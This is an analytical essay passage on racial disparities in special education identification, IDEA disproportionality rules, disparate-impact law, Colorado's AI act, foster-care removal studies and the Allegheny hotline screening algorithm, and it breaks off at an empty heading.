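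Texas provided a better test, though its policy harmed some students. From 2005 the state marked districts as out of compliance if more than 8.5% of their students were in special education. It also limited over-representation by requiring that Black students' share of special education exceed their share of the district by no more than one percentage point, and it set the same limit for Hispanic students. In 2018 federal officials ruled that the 8.5% target violated disability law, but they did not find that the limits on over-representation did.

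Ballis and Heath (2021), in *The Long-Run Impacts of Special Education*, studied the overall cap of 8.5%. Their sample was 227,555 students already in special education in fifth grade before the cap began. They compared districts far above 8.5% with districts near it, across cohorts that spent more or less time under the policy. For a fully exposed student in the average district, the chance of losing services rose by 3.7 percentage points, the chance of completing high school fell by 2.0 points, and the chance of enrolling in college fell by 1.2 points.

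Most of these students kept their services, so the effect on those who lost them must have been much larger. To estimate it, Ballis and Heath took students with milder disabilities and divided the drop in high school completion (2.24 percentage points) by the rise in removals (4.31 points). By this calculation, losing services cut a borderline student's chance of finishing high school by 52 points, and a similar division gives 38 points for college. The estimates are imprecise, and the standard error on the first implies a range of roughly 16 to 88 points. They also assume that the cap harmed students only by removing them from services, not by reducing help for those who stayed.

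Some of the drop in completion may come from graduation rules. Students in special education could sometimes graduate without passing the state exit exam, and they lost that exemption if they were removed from the program. Ballis and Heath doubt that this is the main reason, because completion fell most among students who would probably have taken the exam anyway. They add that never having services might not harm a child in the same way as losing them after getting used to them. Chalkbeat's *Hit hardest by Texas’ illegal special education cap* (2019) also cautions that the results don't clearly show what the services did, and mentions another study that found little benefit for graduation or adult income.

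The limit on Black over-representation had the opposite effect. In *Direct and Spillover Effects of Limiting Minority Student Access to Special Education*, Ballis and Heath found small gains for Black students. They compare the two policies in an article for the Brookings Institution, where every figure is a change relative to the starting rate:

| | Overall cap, all students in special education | Limit on Black over-representation, Black students in special education |
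|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of losing services | +13% | +5.5% |
| High school completion | −2.7% | +2% |
| College enrolment | −3.6% | +4.6% |

Black students also lost services under the overall cap, which increased removals by 15%, and there is suggestive evidence that this harmed them slightly. The limit on Hispanic over-representation produced no gains like those for Black students. Ballis and Heath infer that districts with a high Black share in special education had been misclassifying some Black children, who did better without the label.

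That may be so, but the gains look too large for removal alone to explain. In the first study, about 28% of Black and Hispanic students with milder disabilities lost services by ninth grade and 31% went to college. If those rates apply here, removals rose by about 1.5 percentage points and college enrolment by about 1.4. For removal alone to explain that gain, nearly every additional child removed would have had to go to college when they otherwise wouldn't have. College enrolment also rose by 2.5% among Black students in general education, who had no label to lose. Some of them may have avoided a later misplacement, or the districts may have changed in other ways. Ballis and Heath don't recommend the limit as the best remedy and would rather improve evaluations.

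Other research mostly finds that special education helps students on average. *Does Special Education Work?* (O'Hagan and Stiefel) reviewed 15 studies based on administrative data and concluded that special education improves student outcomes. A New York City study (abstract in Special Education Today's *Reliving the past*) compared the same children before and after they were classified as having a learning disability and found that their academic outcomes improved. But siblings can be worse off. *Sibling Spillovers and Special Education Access* (Ballis, Dieckmann and Rosa, 2025) found that when Texas children became more likely to lose services, their siblings in general education did better in the long run, probably because parents shifted attention and money to them.

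### Why one correction would misfire

Suppose the designers of a screening model assume the Florida shortfall holds nationwide and raise the rate for Black children by 2.4 points everywhere. By Florida's figures, the excess in the whitest schools would grow from 3.8 points to 6.2, while the most heavily minority schools would still be 2.9 points short. If the designers spread the increase across all disabilities, they would also add intellectual disability labels, which Black children already receive more often than predicted. Designers who started from national over-representation and cut the rate everywhere would do the most harm in heavily minority schools.

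The evidence of benefit is also stronger for some labels than for others. Students with learning disabilities made up 60% of the Texas sample and accounted for most of the harm from the overall cap. Students with emotional disturbance made up under 7%, too few for a clear estimate, and Fish argues that this label carries more stigma and often leads to a child's removal from the ordinary classroom. So the best evidence that a label helps comes from a category in which Black children may be under-identified, and there is much less evidence for the labels they seem to be given too often.

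Teachers face the same problem when they decide whether to refer a child for special education. NYU Steinhardt reports that some of the teachers Fish studied resisted referring children of color, to hold them to higher expectations, while others referred them to get them help. Both groups thought they were acting for equity.

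## US rules that treat a disparity as a reason to act

Congress acted on racial disparities in special education while researchers still disagreed about how many children in each group have a disability. Since 1997, IDEA has required states to look for "significant disproportionality" by race, and since 2004 a finding has had financial consequences. A district with a large enough disparity must examine its own practices, whatever the cause.

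### The risk ratio

The Department of Education set the present method in a 2016 regulation, usually called Equity in IDEA. Under the text in eCFR's *Determining significant disproportionality*, a group's "risk" is the share of its children who experience an outcome, such as getting a disability label. The risk ratio divides that figure by the risk for all other children in the district. For groups A and B from the first example:

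risk for A = 140 / 1,000 = 14%

risk for B = 100 / 1,000 = 10%

risk ratio for A = 14 / 10 = 1.4

Each state sets a threshold and flags a district only if a ratio exceeds it. This district is far below a threshold of 2.5, which it would exceed only if its schools labeled at least 251 of A's children while still labeling 100 of B's. Within each category, the same threshold applies to every racial group, including White children.

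States calculate the ratio in 14 categories for seven racial and ethnic groups, which makes up to 98 ratios per district.

| Outcome | Categories | Children compared |
|---|---|---|
| Identification: any disability, plus six specific ones | 7 | All enrolled children |
| Placement: under 40% of the day in a regular class; separate school or residential facility | 2 | Children with disabilities |
| Discipline: suspensions, expulsions and other removals | 5 | Children with disabilities |

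A placement ratio calculated only among children with a disability label can miss a disparity in who gets the label. In an example from the U.S. Department of Education's guidance document *IDEA Part B Regulations Significant Disproportionality (Equity in IDEA)* (2017), 40 of 200 Hispanic children have a label, and 30 of those 40 spend most of the day outside regular classes. Among the 2,000 other children, 200 have a label, and 150 of those 200 spend most of the day outside regular classes. The identification ratio is 2.0, but the placement ratio is 1.0 because three quarters of the labelled children in each group are in separate settings. Yet 15% of all Hispanic children are in those settings, compared with 7.5% of the others. The placement ratio takes the labels as given, so it would still be 1.0 if half of the Hispanic children's labels were mistakes.

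States can skip groups too small for a stable ratio, wait until a district has exceeded the threshold for three years in a row, and exempt districts that are making reasonable progress.

A flagged district must review its policies, revise them if necessary and publish the revisions (Education Law Center, 2025). It must also reserve 15% of its main federal special education grant for early help to pupils. The 2016 rule allows this help to go to children with or without disabilities.

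Before 2016, states chose their own methods, and some of those methods flagged no districts. *Comments on Proposed Revision to Information Collection 1820-0030* (Bonta and Raoul, 2026), a letter from 17 state attorneys general, describes the findings of a 2013 federal audit. Rhode Island, with a threshold of 2.5, required 26 of its 51 districts to act in 2009–10. Pennsylvania, with a threshold of 4, required none of its 600 or more districts to act. *A Small Change in Special Ed. Rules Could Affect Equity, Accountability* (Blad, 2025) reports that only 356 districts nationwide had to act in 2010–11, 73 of them in Louisiana.

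The new method took full effect in 2019, after advocates for parents sued to stop the first Trump administration from delaying it. K-12 Dive (2026) reports that the number of flagged districts doubled between 2018–19 and 2020–21, but only to about 5% of districts. The increase probably came more from the new method than from any change in schools.

### What the ratio leaves out

The risk ratio does not adjust for need, so it is 1.4 whether 100, 140 or 180 children in A have a disability. The Department's 2017 guidance accepted this and gave three possible reasons for over-representation: over-identification in that group, under-identification in other groups, or a disability that really is more common in that group. The guidance omits a fourth possibility, that schools miss children in the over-represented group itself, as they do if 180 children in A have a disability.

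The statute is less neutral than the guidance. The Advocacy Institute's *Proposed change to Annual State Application for IDEA Funds creates confusion* (2025) reproduces its text, which says the reserved money should go particularly to children in groups that were "significantly overidentified". But the test that triggers the spending has measured only over-representation.

The best argument for a raw ratio is that a better rule would be hard to write. Officials who wanted to adjust for need would have to decide by regulation whether to hold test scores equal, which researchers still dispute, and districts would lobby for whichever choice cleared them. A ratio of two percentages gives districts no such choice to lobby over, and a parent can check it with a calculator. Blad reports that Denise Marshall, who heads an association of parents' advocates, compared the rule to a "check engine light".

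A flag ties up 15% of a district's grant, and the district can clear it without finding the cause of the disparity. Suppose groups A and B are the same size, and schools have labelled 300 children in A and 100 in B, for a ratio of 3.0. If the state's threshold is 2.5, the district can reach it by removing 50 labels in A or adding 20 in B. If 250 children in A and 100 in B truly need the label, the first change could be right. If the true numbers are 300 and 120, the second could be. If they are 300 and 100, the labels already match the need, and either change would make them less accurate.

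The Department answered in 2017 that the rule sets no quotas, and that a district using quotas to hold down its numbers would almost certainly break civil rights law. Districts have a separate duty, known as "child find", to locate every child who may need services, but the rule attaches no ratio to it. The rule's ratios will reveal when a district labels one group unusually often, but they may be close to 1 if it misses children in every group.

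Critics expect this asymmetry to discourage identification. Betsy DeVos, education secretary in the first Trump administration, argued that the rule amounted to racial quotas. The America First Policy Institute's *Getting DEI out of IDEA* objects that newly flagged districts moved money into services meant to reduce identification. Paul Morgan told K-12 Dive that his team had repeatedly failed to find the over-identification that would support the rule. Daniel Losen of the National Center for Youth Law replied that he finds large and persistent disparities, particularly in discipline, which the rule also covers.

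There is little evidence on how the rule affects children. Turner and Jackson describe the causal evidence on what reduces disproportionality as limited. Black students made small gains under Texas's limit on Black over-representation, but that limit was far stricter than a ratio of 2.5, so those gains are weak evidence of the rule's effects.

### Federal changes in 2025 and 2026

In August 2025 the Department proposed dropping the section on significant disproportionality from states' annual applications for IDEA money. Several notices, including the Council for Exceptional Children's *ED Proposal Removes Federal Data Collection for Special Education Racial Disparities* (2025), described this as the end of a federal data collection. The Advocacy Institute, which opposed the change, said they had misread the proposal. The section contains a form on which states report changes to their thresholds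 and other settings, and only Alabama and Tennessee filed an update between 2021 and 2025. States would still have to collect the data and flag districts.

The public would no longer be notified when a state changes its method. That is a real loss, given that Rhode Island's threshold flagged half of its districts and Pennsylvania's flagged none.

The U.S. Department of Education's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (January 2026) repeated the proposal and gave reduced paperwork as the reason. Bonta and Raoul calculate from the Department's figures that the change would save each state about eight hours a year. The White House budget office has since approved the revision without change, according to the copy of its records in Class Weekly's *Annual State Application Under Part B of the Individuals with Disabilities Act*.

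A second proposal, from March 2026, would change the performance reports that states send to the federal government. EdTrust's *Joint Comment on Proposed Changes to IDEA, Part B* (2026) objects that the proposal would remove the measures of suspension and expulsion, as well as the count of districts where over-representation in a particular disability results from "inappropriate identification". That count is unusual because it concerns over-identification, which the risk ratio cannot detect.

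In July the Department announced that it planned to amend the 2016 rule itself, but did not say how. *The Federal Update* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm the Bruman Group, reported that a proposal could come as early as August but warned that such timetables have often been wrong. Amending the rule would not end states' duty to look for significant disproportionality, because IDEA requires it. It would change how states look, and the requirement failed before 2016 because of the way they looked then.

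The Department then withdrew 118 guidance documents in early December. One had explained that schools could investigate racial disparities without violating federal civil rights law (Modan, 2026, *Education Department rescinds 118 guidance documents*). The Department called that guidance misleading and said it promoted a political preference for diversity programmes.

### Disparate impact and the burden of proof

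The IDEA rule uses a disparity to start a review, while disparate-impact law can lead to a finding of discrimination without proof of intent. The Supreme Court recognised disparate-impact claims in employment law in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Federal agencies also wrote disparate-impact rules into their regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bars discrimination by race, color or national origin in programmes that receive federal money.

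The burden of proof moves between the parties at each step of a case. Suppose a school district uses a screening model that leads schools to label 14% of children in group A and 10% in group B, and parents in group A consider the extra labels harmful.

1. The challenger shows that the model causes the disparity.
2. The district then has to justify the model, for instance by showing that it picks out children who have disabilities.
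3. If the district succeeds, the challenger can still win by showing that another method would serve the same purpose about as well with a smaller disparity.

When nobody can measure true need, the result depends heavily on who has to prove what. At the second step, the uncertainty counts against the district. It can easily show that the model predicts past labels, but that would be true in all three rows of the original table, including the one in which 40 of A's labels are wrong. At the third step, the uncertainty counts against the challenger, who must use the same poor data to prove that the alternative works as well.

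A rule that prohibits only intentional discrimination puts the whole burden of proof on the challenger. If teachers unintentionally refer too many children from one group, or a model learns to copy their referrals, the rule is not violated, no matter how many of the labels are wrong.

In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The U.S. Department of Justice (2025) removed it from its Title VI regulations that December. The Education Department and the health department both announced the same step on 23 July 2026. The education rule took effect the next day without a public comment period, which ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) describes as unusual for a major change.

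The repeal matters more under Title VI than it would under some other laws, because in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) the Supreme Court stopped private parties from suing over disparate impact under Title VI. After that, only the agencies could enforce the disparate-impact rules.

The U.S. Department of Education's *Rescinding Portions of the Department of Education Title VI Regulations* (2026) argues that Title VI as Congress wrote it covers only intentional discrimination, and that the broader rules raise constitutional problems. The Department makes a practical argument in a press release, saying that the old provisions let demographic data alone establish a violation and so pushed schools to consider race and balance their numbers.

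Sixty civil rights and education groups responded to the rule in the National Center for Youth Law's *Civil Rights Groups Condemn Department of Education Final Rule Weakening Civil Rights* (2026). They argue that discrimination is not always explicit and that the standard exists to remove unjustified barriers, such as discipline policies that look neutral but burden some groups most, even though better alternatives are available. Michael Pillera of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law said in the Associated Press report carried by ABC News that districts may be more likely to keep such policies if they know the Department won't investigate.

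"Data alone" misdescribes the doctrine, since a district that can justify its policy should win unless somebody finds a better one. The Department's point about incentives is stronger. A district that cannot prove its discipline policy necessary, or can't afford to try, may find it easier to bring its suspension rates closer together by race. The press release gives no figures on how many districts did this, and an enforcement case may not show whether a district did. Education Week's *Trump Administration Moves to Limit Fixes for Systemic Racism in Schools* (2026) reports that the Department reached an agreement in 2018 with the schools of Durham, North Carolina, after finding that they disproportionately suspended Black students. A later fall in suspensions there could mean that staff had stopped punishing some children unfairly or that they had started to overlook misconduct.

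Mitropoulos and Hildonen (2026) note in *Disparate-impact enforcement under Title VI eliminated* that state civil rights laws and federal employment protections remain in force, and they expect a legal challenge to the repeal. The IDEA rule also remains in force because it rests on a different statute.

### Colorado's AI act and the charge of false outputs

Colorado's 2024 AI act, Senate Bill 24-205, applies the same idea to AI systems that play a substantial part in important decisions about people, including decisions on education, jobs, loans, housing and health care. It requires developers of these systems and organisations that use them to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination". The act defines this as unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavours people because of race, disability or another protected characteristic.

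In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that the administration considers burdensome. It singled out Colorado's, objecting that a ban on algorithmic discrimination may force AI models to "produce false results" in order to avoid a differential impact on protected groups. Colorado's legislature had already postponed the act from February to June 2026, partly to allow time to try again to rewrite it, so anyone who has to comply should consult the current statute, not the 2024 text described here.

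Whether the objection holds depends on the record. For example, the model that learned from the schools' labels flags 140 children in A and 100 in B. Its developer, worried about liability, adjusts it to flag 100 in each group.

| True need in A | Error in A's total before the adjustment | Error in A's total after it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 too many | none |
| 140 | none | 40 too few |
| 180 | 40 too few | 80 too few |

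The order's charge is correct in the second row, where the record is accurate and the developer's adjustment makes a correct total false. It is also correct in the third row, although the original total there was already wrong. In the first row, the adjustment corrects a false total that would remain if the law left the model alone. The objection is therefore correct only if the record does not overstate A's need, and anyone who wants the adjustment made in every case is assuming that it does.

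The 2024 act did not require the adjustment. It required reasonable care and prohibited only unlawful impacts, so a developer could defend a disparity as justified. The order's claim about what the act "may" do therefore depends on a prediction that developers will equalise their outputs to be safe, much as the Education Department believes schools did with suspensions. Developers could well do so, especially where nobody can prove what the true rates are.

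The word "false" also fits estimates better than decisions. An estimate that a child has a 14% chance of having a disability can be wrong. A decision to evaluate every child whose estimate is above 10% can be wasteful or unfair, but it isn't a factual claim, and a school could change the cutoff without changing any estimate.

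## Foster care: comparing children at equal risk

A child in the United States usually enters foster care after several people make decisions about her family. Someone reports suspected abuse or neglect to a hotline, a screener decides whether it should be investigated, and an investigator visits the home. If the investigator finds enough evidence for the allegation ("substantiates" it) and thinks the child is in imminent danger, the agency asks a court to remove her. Baron, Doyle and colleagues (2023), in *Discrimination in Multi-Phase Systems*, report that 53% of Black children go through an investigation before they turn 18 and 10% spend time in foster care, compared with 28% and 5% of white children. The gap used to be wider. Dettlaff and Boyd (2020), in *Racial Disproportionality and Disparities in the Child Welfare System*, report that Black children's share of the foster care population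 fell from 38% in 2000 to 23%, though they are 14% of all children.

### Two explanations for the gap

Brett Drake, Richard Barth and their co-authors think Black children enter foster care more often mainly because they face more danger, much of it linked to poverty. A 2023 study by Drake and colleagues extended his team's 2011 comparison of disparities in child-protection reports with disparities in independent harms. From 2005 to 2019, Black children were slightly less than twice as likely as white children to be reported to child protective services. Disparities in poverty, single parenthood, teenage births and adults without a high school degree were larger, at roughly two to three times. Disparities in infant mortality, homicide injuries and deaths that agencies attributed to maltreatment were also larger than the disparity in reports. Only accidental deaths had a disparity as small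 as the one in reports.

The team also compared Black and white children after a report, holding equal the child's age and sex, the type of allegation, who reported it, and the income of same-race households in the county. Black children's adjusted odds of entering foster care were 1.21 times white children's in 2007 but 0.78 times by 2017.

Alan Dettlaff, Reiko Boyd and the law professor Dorothy Roberts put more weight on how agencies find and judge families. Dettlaff and Boyd trace the disparity to structural racism, both inside and outside child welfare agencies. The Regulatory Review's *The Regulation of Black Families* (2022) describes the system as intensive surveillance and reports that agencies investigate the families of nearly 3.5 million children a year. The Center for the Study of Social Policy's *Systemically Neglected* (2025) adds that vague definitions of maltreatment leave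 room for bias. In Nonprofit Quarterly's *Abolish the US Child Welfare System*, Dettlaff says that more than 70% of children in foster care are there for neglect and under 15% for physical or sexual harm. He considers neglect largely a matter of poverty.

Their most direct evidence of bias is a 2012 experiment in Minnesota, which Roberts describes in *How Racial Bias Facilitated the US Child Welfare System's Targeting*, a book excerpt on Literary Hub. Researchers sent hundreds of caseworkers a description of a messy home with a photograph of a dishevelled bedroom. They digitally added a Black baby to the bed in some photographs and a white baby in others, and left the rest without a baby. Caseworkers were significantly more likely to see neglect when the baby was Black. Like Rachel Fish's experiments with teachers, this one rules out real differences between families as the cause, but it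 doesn't show how often such a judgement leads to a removal.

Barth, Berrick and colleagues (2022), in *Research to Consider While Effectively Re-Designing Child Welfare Services*, answer the surveillance argument with studies of families who received public services. Two of these studies put the increase in reports at under 2%, far less than expected if contact with professionals generated many reports. Professionals legally required to report suspected maltreatment also account for a smaller share of reports where poverty is higher, the reverse of what the surveillance argument predicts. Neglect features in over 70% of maltreatment deaths, so a neglect case isn't necessarily a mild one.

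The two sides also read the same studies differently. Roberts cites research from Texas as evidence that caseworkers remove Black children at a lower level of risk. Drake and Barth reply that one of these studies, led by Dettlaff, found no racial disparity in substantiation after adjusting for income. A disparity appeared only when the researchers also held caseworkers' risk scores equal. If the scores were accurate, caseworkers were substantiating allegations against Black families at lower risk, as Roberts argues, but the disparity could come from the scores themselves if caseworkers had scored Black families too low. Test scores raise the same problem in special education, though the scores here are based on a caseworker's opinion.

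Both camps cite the same 2013 study, led by Emily Putnam-Hornstein. Dettlaff and Boyd cite it for the higher rates of reports and substantiated cases among Black children, and Barth's team for the lower rates among Black children who are poor. These findings can both be true, because the first compares all children and the second compares only poor children. A commentary on Barth's article, *Reflections on the Use of Evidence in Child Welfare* (2022), argues that the disagreement persists partly because researchers habitually mischaracterise and overgeneralise findings.

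A deeper objection to adjusting for poverty is that, if agencies mistake poverty for neglect, the adjustment removes from the comparison the injustice that the critics allege. *New Frames for Persisting Problems* (Boyd, Dettlaff and colleagues, 2022) criticises such statistical controls and the use of administrative data as a "gold standard", and urges the field to move past the debate over bias and need. Drake's team expected a similar objection to their benchmarks, that racism also affects infant mortality and birthweight. They reply that biased caseworkers can't have caused those disparities. This is a fair answer to the charge that reporters single out Black families, as long as the benchmarks track maltreatment, but it doesn't address the charge that agencies remove children for being poor. The team accepts that agencies may over-report children of every race.

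### Outcomes that removal hides

To test whether agencies treat children at equal risk the same way, a researcher would compare removal rates for Black and white children who would be maltreated if left at home, and then do the same for those who would not. But nobody can observe what would have happened at home to a child who was removed. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the decision under study determines which cases have a recorded outcome. A model trained to predict maltreatment from agency records has the same gap in its data.

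The table uses averages from 244,576 Michigan investigations between 2008 and 2019, scaled to 1,000 children in each group. Baron and colleagues used a new investigation within six months as a stand-in for maltreatment.

| Per 1,000 investigated children | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | 42 | 30 |
| Left at home and investigated again | 139 | 164 |
| Removed, later risk at home unknown | 42 | 30 |

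Investigators removed more Black children, although the Black children they left at home were less likely to have another investigation. Investigators may have removed the Black children in most danger and left a safer group at home, so this pattern doesn't prove unequal treatment. The number of Black children at risk could be anywhere from 139 to 181, depending on how many of the 42 removed children would have had another investigation had they stayed home.

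### What investigators who rarely remove children reveal

Baron and colleagues narrowed that range by using the way Michigan assigns cases. The hotline sends each call to the available screener who has waited longest, and local offices generally rotate cases among investigators. Each screener or investigator therefore gets a nearly random sample of the cases for that place and time. The researchers left out sexual abuse cases and repeat reports within a year, which offices assign differently. They also checked that children's characteristics didn't predict how strict their investigator was.

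Some investigators remove almost nobody. Their cases are much like everyone else's and nearly all of the children stay at home, so the rate of new investigations among those children is close to what it would be for all children if none were removed. The researchers plotted each investigator's rate of new investigations against her removal rate, fitted a line for each race, and extended it to a removal rate of zero. This gave a risk of 15.5% for Black children and 17.5% for white children. Curved lines gave very similar answers because many investigators had removal rates close to zero. Economists had earlier used the same method to study bail.

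The rest is subtraction. If 155 of 1,000 Black children would have had another investigation at home, and 139 did, then 16 of the 42 removed children were at risk. In general,

removal rate among children at risk = 1 − (share left at home and investigated again) / (share who would be investigated again if all stayed home).

| Per 1,000 investigated children | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| At risk if all stayed home | 155 | 175 |
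| At risk and removed | 16 | 11 |
| Removal rate among those at risk | 10.3% | 6.3% |
| Removal rate among the rest | 3.1% | 2.3% |

These are rough figures from statewide averages. Baron and colleagues made the calculation separately for each investigator and adjusted for zip code and year. They found removal rates of 13.4% and 7.6% for children at risk, and 2.9% and 2.1% for the rest. They then averaged the two gaps, weighting each by the share of children it covers, and called the result an unwarranted disparity, which was 1.7 percentage points for investigators. The measure is closely related to equalized odds, which requires both gaps to be zero.

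The same method, applied to 206,570 hotline calls, showed that screeners were 5 percentage points more likely to send a call to investigation if it was about a Black child than if it was about a white child with the same potential for future maltreatment. With both stages combined, calls about Black children were 1.1 percentage points more likely to end in foster care than calls about white children at equal risk. The researchers describe this as 55% more likely, since only 2% of all calls end in foster care. The 1.1-point gap is slightly larger than the raw gap of 0.9 points because the white children in these calls had higher measured risk.

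Screeners accounted for 13% to 19% of the disparity in foster care, and investigators accounted for the rest. The exact split depends on the order in which the calculation separates the two stages. The screeners' share is small because few investigations end in removal, so most of the extra investigations of Black children don't lead to foster care.

The method assumes that investigators affect later risk only by removing children. Investigators can also refer parents to services, but few parents appear to use them (5% to 10% for one common programme). The researchers calculate that about 60% of parents would have to use the services before these could fully explain the disparity.

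Drake's team found lower odds of foster care for Black children after a report, but Baron and colleagues applied a cruder version of their own method to the same national records and put the investigators' disparity in the average state at between 0.3 and 1.7 points. The two teams held different things equal. Drake's adjustment for local income can remove a disparity that arises because agencies treat poor families more harshly, while Baron's measure counts it. Where investigated Black children have a lower measured risk, as in Michigan, even equal removal rates would be a disparity on Baron's measure.

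### Too many Black removals or too few white ones

The disparity is largest among children at high risk, meaning those who would have another investigation if left at home. In this group, 8.5% of calls about Black children ended in foster care, compared with 4.5% of calls about white children. Among the other children, the gap was about half a percentage point and was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

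The disparity looks different when measured in numbers of children rather than rates. About 14% of calls concern a child at high risk. In 10,000 calls, a 4-point gap in that group comes to about 55 removals, and a half-point gap among everyone else comes to about 43. If the smaller estimate is right, more than two-fifths of the disparity involves children who would have had no new investigation at home. For these children, removal was clearly the error, because the agency separated them from their families without making them safer.

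Michigan could close the gap in placement rates between high-risk Black and white children by removing fewer Black children or more white children from their homes. It isn't clear which is better, because that depends on whether foster care helps the children whose placement would change.

Baron and Max Gross had studied the effects of foster care in Michigan by comparing similar children who happened to get stricter or more lenient investigators. Foster care reduced later maltreatment and adult contact with the criminal justice system, and improved school attendance, test scores and high school graduation. The benefits were similar for Black and white children. On this evidence, Baron and colleagues suggest that Michigan removes too few high-risk white children. They estimate that lowering the Black removal rate to match the white one would widen the Black–white gap in adult convictions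 by 10%.

But Joseph Doyle, one of Baron's co-authors, had earlier found in Illinois that children on the margin of removal tended to do better if they stayed at home. If the same were true in Michigan, the disparity there would suggest that too many Black children were removed. *Outcomes following child welfare services* (Barth, Jonson-Reid and colleagues, 2020) found no robust evidence that involvement with the child welfare system makes children's outcomes worse, but few of the studies it reviewed focused on Black children.

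The Michigan and Illinois studies measure the effect of removal on children about whom investigators disagree. To choose between the two conclusions, researchers would need to measure that effect for high-risk children, separately by race. They would need to know what happens to white children who stayed home but whom a stricter investigator would have removed, and to Black children who were removed but whom a more lenient investigator would have left at home. They would also have to follow the children into adulthood and count the harm to parents. The answer could differ between states if foster homes are better in some than in others.

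The gap may depend partly on the investigator's race. White investigators, who are 86% of the workforce studied, removed high-risk Black children at a rate 8.4 percentage points higher than high-risk white children. Black investigators removed high-risk white children more often, by 5.7 points. Baron and colleagues suspect that investigators give families of their own race the benefit of the doubt, in which case the problem would be leniency towards white parents. However, the difference between white and Black investigators shrinks and is no longer statistically significant after adjustment for other traits of the investigators and their caseloads.

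A policy of removing more high-risk white children is hard to carry out because investigators don't know which children are high-risk. In a follow-up, *Unwarranted Disparity in High-Stakes Decisions*, Baron, Doyle and colleagues (2024) simulated an algorithm that predicts whether a child will be investigated again and recommends removal above a cutoff. Cutoffs of 29.9% predicted risk for white children and 24.2% for Black children matched investigators' existing removal rates. Lowering the white cutoff to 28.6% equalised removals among high-risk children at the investigation stage, and lowering it to 28.0% also offset the screeners' disparity. But a lower cutoff would also mean removing some white children who would have been safe at home, and the researchers say they can't tell whether the policy would do more good than harm.

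### Whether a new investigation means maltreatment

A new investigation happens only if someone reports the family again and a screener accepts the report, so it is the kind of record whose accuracy Drake and Dettlaff dispute.

Suppose first that people report Black families too readily, as Roberts believes. Some Black children would then count as high-risk although they were in no danger. Baron and colleagues point out that this would make their estimate of the overall disparity too low, because inflated risk makes removals of Black children look more justified. But over-reporting would also weaken their case that white children are under-placed, since some of the "high-risk" Black children whom investigators removed would have been safe at home.

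If people miss more maltreatment in Black families, some of the disparity would be a response to real danger that the records don't show. But the missed danger would have to be very large to account for all of it. Suppose investigators treated Black children as they treat white children, removing 7.6% of those at risk and 2.1% of the rest. They would reach the actual removal rate for Black children, 4.2%, only if about 38% of those children were at risk, compared with the 15.5% estimated from new investigations.

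That calculation treats all maltreatment as equally serious. A new investigation could concern a missed doctor's appointment or a broken arm. If the high-risk Black children faced worse harm on average, a higher removal rate could be right. Baron and colleagues partly tested this by counting only new investigations that agencies substantiated, or that led to foster care, and found similar disparities. They also got similar results for calls from professionals and calls from relatives or neighbours. These checks rule out some explanations, but they wouldn't detect a bias that reporters and caseworkers share. Hospital records of injuries would be a better test, because they don't depend on a second call to the hotline.

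The agency's record of race is also imperfect. Investigators can change a child's recorded race, and the original study included only children recorded as Black or white. The follow-up matched 96% of investigated children to school records, where parents state the child's race. The agency's data listed a different race, usually "multiracial" or "other", for about 9% of the children whose parents called them white and 11% of those whose parents called them Black.

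The miscoded Black children were slightly less likely than other Black children to have a new investigation, which suggests that investigators were not recoding risky Black children to hide a pattern of removals. Still, the miscoding would have hidden part of the disparity from an auditor who used only the agency's race field. By parents' descriptions, the gap in removals of high-risk children was 8.3 percentage points, an imprecise estimate with a standard error of 3.7 points. About 24% of that gap, or 2.0 points, came from children whom the agency had recorded as neither Black nor white.

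## Child-abuse hotlines: algorithms that predict removal

Some child protection agencies now show hotline screeners a computer prediction about the child in each report. The best-known system is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, has used since August 2016. It predicts whether the agency will later remove the child from home, so its training data include past removal decisions, whose fairness is disputed.

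### From a call to a score

Pennsylvania law requires an investigation of every report that alleges abuse as the statute defines it. The other reports mostly allege neglect, and a screener decides which to investigate. The tool affects only these other reports, which made up 85% of those studied in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026). The tool works in five steps.

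1. The software gathers records on everyone in the report, including earlier reports, court and jail records, use of other county services, and the child's birth record. Race is not an input.
2. For each child, it estimates the probability that a court will order removal within two years if the agency investigates.
3. It converts that probability into a score from 1 to 20. Each score covers about a twentieth of the children in the data used to test the model, so 20 means the top 5%. It doesn't mean that removal is nearly certain, and in fact fewer than half of the children who score 20 are removed.
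4. The screener sees only the highest score in the household. If it is above 17 and a child is 16 or younger, the screen shows a high-risk warning instead of a number, and an investigation follows unless a supervisor agrees to drop the case. Some low-scoring households get a recommendation not to investigate, which the screener can ignore.
5. In all other cases the screener weighs the score against the allegation and decides. Investigators never see the score.

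Before 2016, screeners could look up most of the same records but had little guidance on how to weigh them. According to Allegheny County's own account, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, screeners were turning away 27% of the highest-risk cases and investigating 48% of the lowest-risk ones. If those risk levels came from the model, as seems likely, the figures show how often screeners disagreed with it, not how often they were wrong.

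### Why developers chose removal

*Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare* (Moon, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) explains that developers have to predict a substitute for maltreatment, such as a new report or a foster placement. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026), a study of a similar tool in Colorado, says the tool's developers chose removal because it is one of the firmer signs of serious concern in an agency's own records. Anyone can report a family on a suspicion, but a removal usually takes an investigator and a court.

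Using removal to stand in for danger assumes that past removals followed danger equally closely in every group. Suppose that 10% of children in each of two groups are in serious danger, and that agencies removed 80% of the endangered children in one group but only 50% in the other. If they removed no other children, the removal rates are 8% and 5%. A model that predicted removal perfectly would rate the first group as riskier, although the danger is the same. Leaving out race doesn't prevent this, as with the school labels. The Michigan evidence suggests that agencies remove Black children more readily at equal risk.

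The removal record can also understate danger, because the data don't distinguish an endangered child whom the agency left at home from a safe one. And the model learns only from cases that earlier screeners chose to investigate.

Once the tool is in use, it affects the data used to train later versions. A high score makes an investigation more likely, and an investigation can lead to a removal, which counts as evidence that the score was right.

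### Criticisms of the Allegheny tool

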